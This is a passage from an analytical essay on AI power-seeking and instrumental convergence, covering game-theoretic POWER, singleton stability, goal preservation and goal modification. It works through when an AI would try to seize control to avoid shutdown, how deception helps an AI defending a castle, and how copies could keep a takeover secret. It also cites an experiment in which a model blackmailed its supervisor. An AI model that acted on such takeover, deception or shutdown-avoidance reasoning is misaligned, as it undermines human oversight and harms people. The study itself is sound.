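They then considered constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number $c$. They proved that the players' POWER adds up to at least $c$, and to exactly $c$ only in equilibrium. This follows because each player's best response earns at least as much as its current strategy, and the rewards from the current strategies add up to $c$.

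In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, then $c$ is 1. If both players always choose rock, each could win every time by switching to paper, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. If both choose among the three moves with equal probability, neither can expect more than 0.5, so the total is 1. A player who switches from always choosing rock to choosing at random doesn't gain any POWER, but reduces the opponent's from 1 to 0.5, because the opponent can no longer exploit the habit.

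So when goals are completely opposed and everyone plays well, one player can gain POWER only if another loses it. This is not very surprising, because in equilibrium each player is already doing as well as it can, so its POWER equals its expected reward, and the rewards have a fixed total. The theorem is more useful away from equilibrium, where it implies that several players can all have the means to win at the same time, as long as none of them has realized it.

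People and AIs are unlikely to have completely opposed goals. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, a follow-up, treats constant-sum games as one end of a scale and games in which all players get the same reward as the other. POWER need not be scarce when all players get the same reward. If two people carrying a sofa find a tool that makes the job twice as valuable to both, they both gain POWER. No general theorem covers the cases in between, where an AI and its users want some of the same things.

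Tarsney gives a more extreme example, in which some friends are ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but each would agree to any other topping if someone asked for it. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous once people want different things and won't defer, because one person then has the power to get an outcome only if the others can't prevent it.

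Even among the friends, each has this power only as long as they don't all use it, because if two of them asked for different pizzas at once, at least one wouldn't get their choice. But the example shows that an agent could become extremely capable without reducing anyone else's power, provided it deferred to them, and that the danger comes from a capable agent that is unwilling to defer.

An AI could be given the goal of increasing people's power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) develops a measure of people's long-term power, and algorithms for an AI that tries to increase this measure without maximising it. The paper cautiously concludes that this might be safer than having the AI directly maximise a utility function. Such an AI might still seek resources and information, since it would need them to help people. Whether it would let people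 switch it off depends on whether the measure counts that ability as part of their power, and on how much weight the ability gets compared with what the AI could do for them by staying on.

### What would keep a singleton in place?

A singleton that is hard to overthrow may still fall eventually. If it has a 1% chance of falling each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century but only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the annual chance instead starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the singleton has about an 86% chance of lasting forever. So Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton might be perpetually stable requires its annual chance of falling to keep shrinking quickly.

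Outsiders could threaten the leader. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, argues that a challenger needs much less capability than the leader because it only has to resist control, which usually takes less time to achieve than the ability to control everyone. The leader may also not know that a challenger exists, particularly if small teams can build advanced AI in secret. This argument is good for the period before a singleton forms but weaker afterwards, because a singleton that controls the supply of chips and electricity could make secret projects much harder.

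Insiders are a more familiar threat to human rulers. Suppose three officials command equal forces and divide a prize of 1 among themselves, and any two can overpower the third. If a coup destroys none of the prize, no division is safe, because some pair always holds two thirds or less and could take everything. Equal shares become stable once a coup destroys more than a third of the prize, because the two plotters would end up with less than the two thirds they already hold. Davidson has a similar worry that a bloc which outgrows the world might later split, though through growth instead of force.

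Bostrom expected an AI to have fewer problems of this kind, since its parts could all share one goal. Wu overstates this point by writing that betrayal "will never happen", because whether copies of a program become rivals depends on their goal. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, two copies want the same thing, and neither cares which of them is in charge. But if the goal is to keep itself running, each copy wants to keep *itself* running, so they become rivals when there isn't enough computing power for both. Copies that learn from different experiences could also develop different goals. The officials' game applies to copies that each want a share, but not to those that care only about a common total.

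A human-led singleton may be most at risk while it is replacing people with machines. A general who learns that robots will take over the army next year is in much the same position as the established state in the two-period example. The general is strong now but will be weak later, and cannot hold the ruler to a promise of a comfortable retirement. If the ruler stays in power through that year, the generals are no longer a threat, and the ruler's position depends on whether the robots obey.

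## Parts of the arguments that no model captures

Whether a ruler's robots obey depends on their goals, which nearly all the models so far take as given. The models also leave open how far an agent would go to achieve its goal, whether that goal would last, and what counts as one agent. People still support these steps with informal arguments.

### How far an agent would go

Thorstad separates three claims that often go together under the name of instrumental convergence:

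- *Goal realisation:* certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit:* they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he at least wants to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek power over the whole world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

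He complains that the best-known theorems don't show that a machine would try to take over. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents tend to avoid shutdown. In the argument for catastrophe, that conclusion helps answer the objection that people could simply switch off a machine that was trying to take over.

The complaint is fair, but as Thorstad allows, an agent might think that it could avoid shutdown only by disempowering humanity. The strength of this motive would depend on numbers that the theorems leave out. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for every year it is on, and people have a 1% chance of switching it off each year. It can accept this risk or try at the start to remove everyone's ability to switch it off. If it tries and fails, it gets nothing.

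| Discount rate γ | Value of accepting the risk | Value of a successful attempt | Chance of success that makes trying worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 | 9% |

All three agents prefer staying on to being switched off, so a theorem about avoiding shutdown applies equally to all of them. But the least patient agent would try to take control from people only if it were almost sure of winning, while the most patient would try even with a one-in-ten chance.

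Defenders of the argument can also reply that an agent far more capable than everyone else might have to give up very little to gain power, whereas a human who wants to seize a country usually has to spend years on it and risk death. Tarsney found convergence most predictive in the case of near-total power. Suppose the agent's best outcome is worth 1 and it expects 0.6 if it leaves people alone. If attempting a takeover lowers its payoff by 0.01 and has a 99% chance of producing the best outcome, and failure is otherwise worth 0, the agent's expected gain from trying is 0.38.

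This is a good reply to anyone who expects an AI to hold back because taking over would be difficult. It doesn't affect Thorstad's kind of restraint, since he would stay out of the bank even if robbing it were effortless. That restraint depends on whether the agent dislikes disempowering people by more than 0.38. Thorstad says it might not, either because it gives human disempowerment far too little weight or because it cares so much about something else that an achievable amount of it could outweigh the harm. The shutdown theorems can't represent either weight, because their states contain no people.

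Thorstad doubts that developers will build agents with such extreme priorities. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research into a cure for cancer, a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that it could recognise the harm, which one could not expect of a program hard-coded to cure cancer quickly. It is much weaker evidence about how the model would weigh the harm when acting, since the model that blackmailed its supervisor in the experiment by Lynch and colleagues could presumably have explained what is wrong with blackmail.

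### Which goals are likely

Discussions of what an advanced AI would value usually start from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis implies that a highly intelligent machine could care only about paperclips, but not that anyone is likely to build such a machine.

Tarsney and others get the probabilities a forecast needs by assuming symmetry, which makes every reshuffled version of a goal equally likely. Tarsney defends this assumption as a way to represent ignorance, because someone who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it favours one outcome over another. But developers do know something about the agent, because they choose the data and the rewards, and training works by favouring some outcomes over others. A proper theory of training would start from those choices and give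 the probability of each goal that could result. It would almost certainly break the symmetry, but nobody can yet say in which direction or by how much.

Without such a theory, people have conflicting expectations. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of online notes to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that current methods can produce an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers struggle to predict or shape. Thorstad expects the variety to shrink. One failure he discusses is an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks errors like this depend on very simple systems, and that broader training makes them rarer, as it does in people. That is plausible for errors as crude as hoarding keys, but less reassuring about goals that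 differ from the intended one only in situations that training never covered, where nobody has had a chance to correct them.

Tarsney suggests a version of the argument that depends less on the missing theory. It assumes only that developers can't be very confident, before they deploy an agent, that training has removed a tendency to seek power. It doesn't require the goals of real systems to be random. He leaves open whether alignment will be that hard. He adds that the exact probability matters little, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

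Much smaller chances could also matter if there are many agents. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of producing an agent with a dangerous goal, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them does. If they all use the same methods and make the same mistakes, that chance could be as low as 5%, but all ten would then produce dangerous agents if any of them did. The theorems are about what *most* goals favour, but neither figure depends on that, so a dangerous goal can matter even if it is rare.

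### Useful compared with what?

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* criticises an earlier step, the inference from what would help with a goal to what an agent has reason to do. Almost all philosophers accept that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. The natural reading of "promotes" is that the action raises the probability of achieving the goal, but it isn't clear what baseline that probability should be compared with.

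One suggestion is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin's counterexample is an applicant who will certainly get a job by doing nothing and will certainly lose it by following up. Doing nothing promotes the applicant's goal, but it can't make the goal more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin finds similar problems with other baselines and concludes that promotion is always a comparison between two actions. Doing A *rather than B* promotes a goal if the goal is more likely given A than given B.

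The claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete unless the alternative is specified. If the alternative is to acquire nothing, the claim is plausible but not very alarming, because few agents will face only those two options. If the alternative is to acquire a moderate amount, the claim would be alarming, but Sharadin thinks it is false for many goals. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum can buy it as easily with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin compares the original argument to a warning that a man called Brett is more likely to get whatever he wants by eating people than by eating poison. This is no reason to fear Brett unless people and poison are the only things he can eat.

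The gum example is less convincing than it seems, because a million dollars would help if the price had gone up or the only banknote were torn. Sharadin's definition counts any increase in the chance of success as promoting the goal, so the extra money qualifies even if it only raises that chance from 99.9% to 99.99%. For the same reason, Bostrom's agent with a goal of exactly 32 paperclips wants unlimited resources to check the count.

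But such a small increase gives the agent only a very weak reason. The million dollars adds 0.09 percentage points, so an agent with even a 0.1% chance of missing the shop's closing time while it gets the money does better to buy the gum now. Sharadin sets the strength of reasons aside in this paper but suspects that reasons to acquire extreme resources are usually extremely weak. If so, the danger depends on the agent either being able to acquire them with almost no effort or risk, as it might if it had no serious rivals, or having an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. An argument meant to work whatever the agent wants can't assume such a goal.

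### Would an agent keep its goal?

Omohundro and Bostrom expected advanced agents to protect their goals from change. Most of the formal models can't test this, because they assume that goals stay fixed. Tarsney's agents, for instance, are certain that their utilities will stay the same. Gallow's model does let the agent change its desires, and he found a bias towards keeping them.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). The argument for goal preservation appeals only to means-rationality.

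A critic in the online discussion of the paper simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. By the second day she no longer wants to paint the wall, and she leaves it unfinished. She doesn't fail on either day to carry out a goal that she has at the time. According to Southan and colleagues, she has therefore never been irrational about means.

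The critic answers that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she wants the wall to be blue and can see that it won't be unless she keeps her goal. Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that means-rationality doesn't forbid her from setting herself up to fail at a goal she will have given up by then. The critic responds that means-rationality requires taking the necessary means, rather than avoiding failure, and that keeping the goal is one of those means.

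The critic seems to be right if Marian wants a blue wall. Southan and colleagues would have a stronger case if she wanted only to avoid failing at whatever goal she has at the time. A machine could be built either way. For example, a machine might be able to make 10 paperclips a day for two days, or switch its goal overnight and make 30 cakes on the second day.

| What the machine adds up | If it keeps its goal | If it switches | Choice |
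|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made on the first day | 10 | 10 | No preference |
| Paperclips made on both days | 20 | 10 | Keep the goal |
| Each day's output of whatever it wants that day | 20 | 40 | Switch |

The standard expected-utility maximiser is the machine in the middle row. Several readers in the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* assumed that the paper was about one of the other machines. One reader cited earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, who found that an agent resists changes to its goal if it judges the future by its current goal. Another noted that machines like the one in the bottom row would want to give themselves very easy goals.

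Southan replied that the argument isn't about any particular utility function and doesn't predict that AIs will change their goals. Keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The claim is only that instrumental rationality doesn't prohibit giving it up. Southan also found it plausible that developers will build AIs that protect their goals, partly because humans protect theirs, but pointed out that this relies on more assumptions than Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to make. The practical question is therefore which kind of machine tends to result from training, and the models leave it out by assuming the middle row.

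### Gaining by changing one's goal

An agent that judges everything by its present goal may still have reason to change that goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this exception, which Omohundro had illustrated with a desire for revenge, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. They give three conditions: the agent must expect the change to bring better results by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of the change.

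When others respond to an agent's goal itself, the agent can sometimes serve its old goal better by adopting a new one than by only behaving as if it had. Suppose an AI gains 5 if Alice cooperates, and it promises her a reward that would make it lose 2. Once she has cooperated, it has no reason to give her the reward, so she doesn't believe the promise and the AI gets nothing. If it visibly alters itself so that it would rather lose 2 than break a promise, Alice cooperates, and the AI gains 3 by the standard of its old goal.

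An AI that changed its own goal could solve the commitment problem that led to war in the two-year example, where the rising state couldn't bind itself to hand over part of the prize once it was strong. If the AI had visibly come to value keeping the deal, it could make that promise. But, as Miller and colleagues point out, an agent that can change its goal once can do so again. It could also hide a program that later restores the old goal. Others would know this and trust it less.

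Complete honesty isn't always an advantage either. In one example, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the fields if they can't tell which it is. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong if it is, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If destruction means a loss of 10 and a raid means a loss of 2, the honest AI loses 5 on average, while a known liar loses only 2 because attackers can't rely on what it says.

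An agent can agree to a series of changes to its goal and end up with the opposite of the goal it started with. In one story, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser become allies by each giving half weight to both objects. They then meet a stronger AI that wants as many thumbtacks and as few paperclips as possible, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If war would leave them with 20 of each object, and surrender would mean 60 thumbtacks and no paperclips, then by their shared goal surrender scores 30 and war scores 20. The original paperclip maximiser ends up wanting as few paperclips as possible, although it agreed to every change. It could have prevented this by including in its first change a rule against any later change that was worse by its original goal.

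None of this applies to an agent far ahead of everyone else, because it doesn't need to influence others. At the other extreme, Miller and colleagues suggest that intense competition could push all the surviving AIs towards nearly the same utility function, one suited to winning allies and deterring enemies. They present this as a counterexample to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence *in any environment*. They do not reject the weak form, that almost any such combination is possible in some suitable environment.

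Miller and colleagues argue from examples and don't derive how far goals would move or where they would settle. But if they are even partly right, it is a mistake to draw each agent's goal at random before the agents compete, because the competition would help determine the goals. They add that this doesn't weaken the case for taking the risks seriously.

### Capability as one number

Growth and race models usually describe each rival by a single number. This works well enough if all abilities improve together, or if a rival can easily use one ability to acquire another, but neither is safe to assume. OpenAI's agents, for example, were far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models, though both tasks are part of the same job.

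Adding up abilities also assumes that a surplus of one makes up for a shortage of another. An AI that scores 10 for research, 2 for persuasion and 0 for force has the same total as one that scores 4 for each. The first might win if a single scientific breakthrough is enough to take control, but the second might win if taking control requires making weapons, persuading people to cooperate and defeating those who refuse.

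A single number cannot always represent an AI's ability to win conflicts with other AIs. Suppose there are three AIs and three relevant abilities, and in any conflict between two of the AIs, the one that is better at two or more abilities wins. The first AI could then beat the second, the second could beat the third, and the third could beat the first.

| | Research | Persuasion | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
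| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, then giving each agent a single number cannot predict who wins, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. There is also no leader for the others to catch. In Langley's model, by contrast, agents that follow the same rule never change places unless there is noise.

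The abilities also work at different speeds and face different defences. An AI that has designed a weapon still needs a factory to make it, while one that is only good at research but extremely persuasive might get people to hand over their factories. Nuclear weapons may deter an attack by force, but they offer little protection against an AI adviser that everyone trusts.

Some growth models treat software and industry separately, but none includes persuasion as a separate quantity. Persuasion would be hard to add because its effect depends on who is listening and what they already believe, and because it has no natural unit like joules or dollars.

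### Who is the agent?

The same table illustrates a problem inside a laboratory or a government. If the rows are three plans, A, B and C, and the columns are three directors' ratings of them, then two of the three directors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A board that decides by majority vote therefore has no stable ranking of the plans, although each director does. The board resembles Omohundro's traveller, who goes round from city to city, and whoever chooses the order of the votes can choose the result.

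A model that gives a state or a company a single utility function assumes that the state or company has settled its internal disagreements. The model may therefore wrongly predict that a company will exploit a large lead when its board is too divided to act, or that a state will keep an agreement to pause when one of its laboratories has strong reasons to continue.

Omohundro expected an advanced AI to remove such inconsistencies from itself. Rohin Shah and others have argued that this kind of reasoning doesn't establish that advanced AI will consistently pursue particular outcomes. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that there is at least a pressure in that direction. But that pressure may not be enough to make the AI consistent. All three directors may agree that going round in circles is wasteful, but each would end it by settling on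 a different plan.

Advanced AI might not be a general agent. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reviews a model by Eric Drexler in which superintelligence consists of many narrow services, each built for a particular task, such as designing chips or planning deliveries. If no service has a goal that covers the whole system, the system has no end for which it would seek means. But the people and companies that combine the services have goals, and they could still use the system to seek power.

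*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the usual scenarios treat even a single AI as too unified, with one overriding goal that determines everything else it does. A single utility function can cover many values, but the paper's more serious point is that a mixture of values rules out in advance most of the astronomical number of steps that might lead to a goal, and leaves those that have worked before.

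An agent in the formal models chooses the best of all the plans open to it. But an agent that filters out some plans before comparing them might never consider a takeover, however well it would serve its goals. This protection is weaker for a system designed to find new solutions, because its designers want it to consider plans that nobody has tried.

Treating many copies of an AI as one decision-maker can make a takeover look much easier than it would be. Suppose a plan requires 1,000 copies to keep a secret. If each has an independent 1% chance of telling someone, the chance that all stay silent is about 0.004%. If they all make the same decision, the chance is 99%. Real copies would fall in between, since they start out identical but work on different tasks and receive different information.
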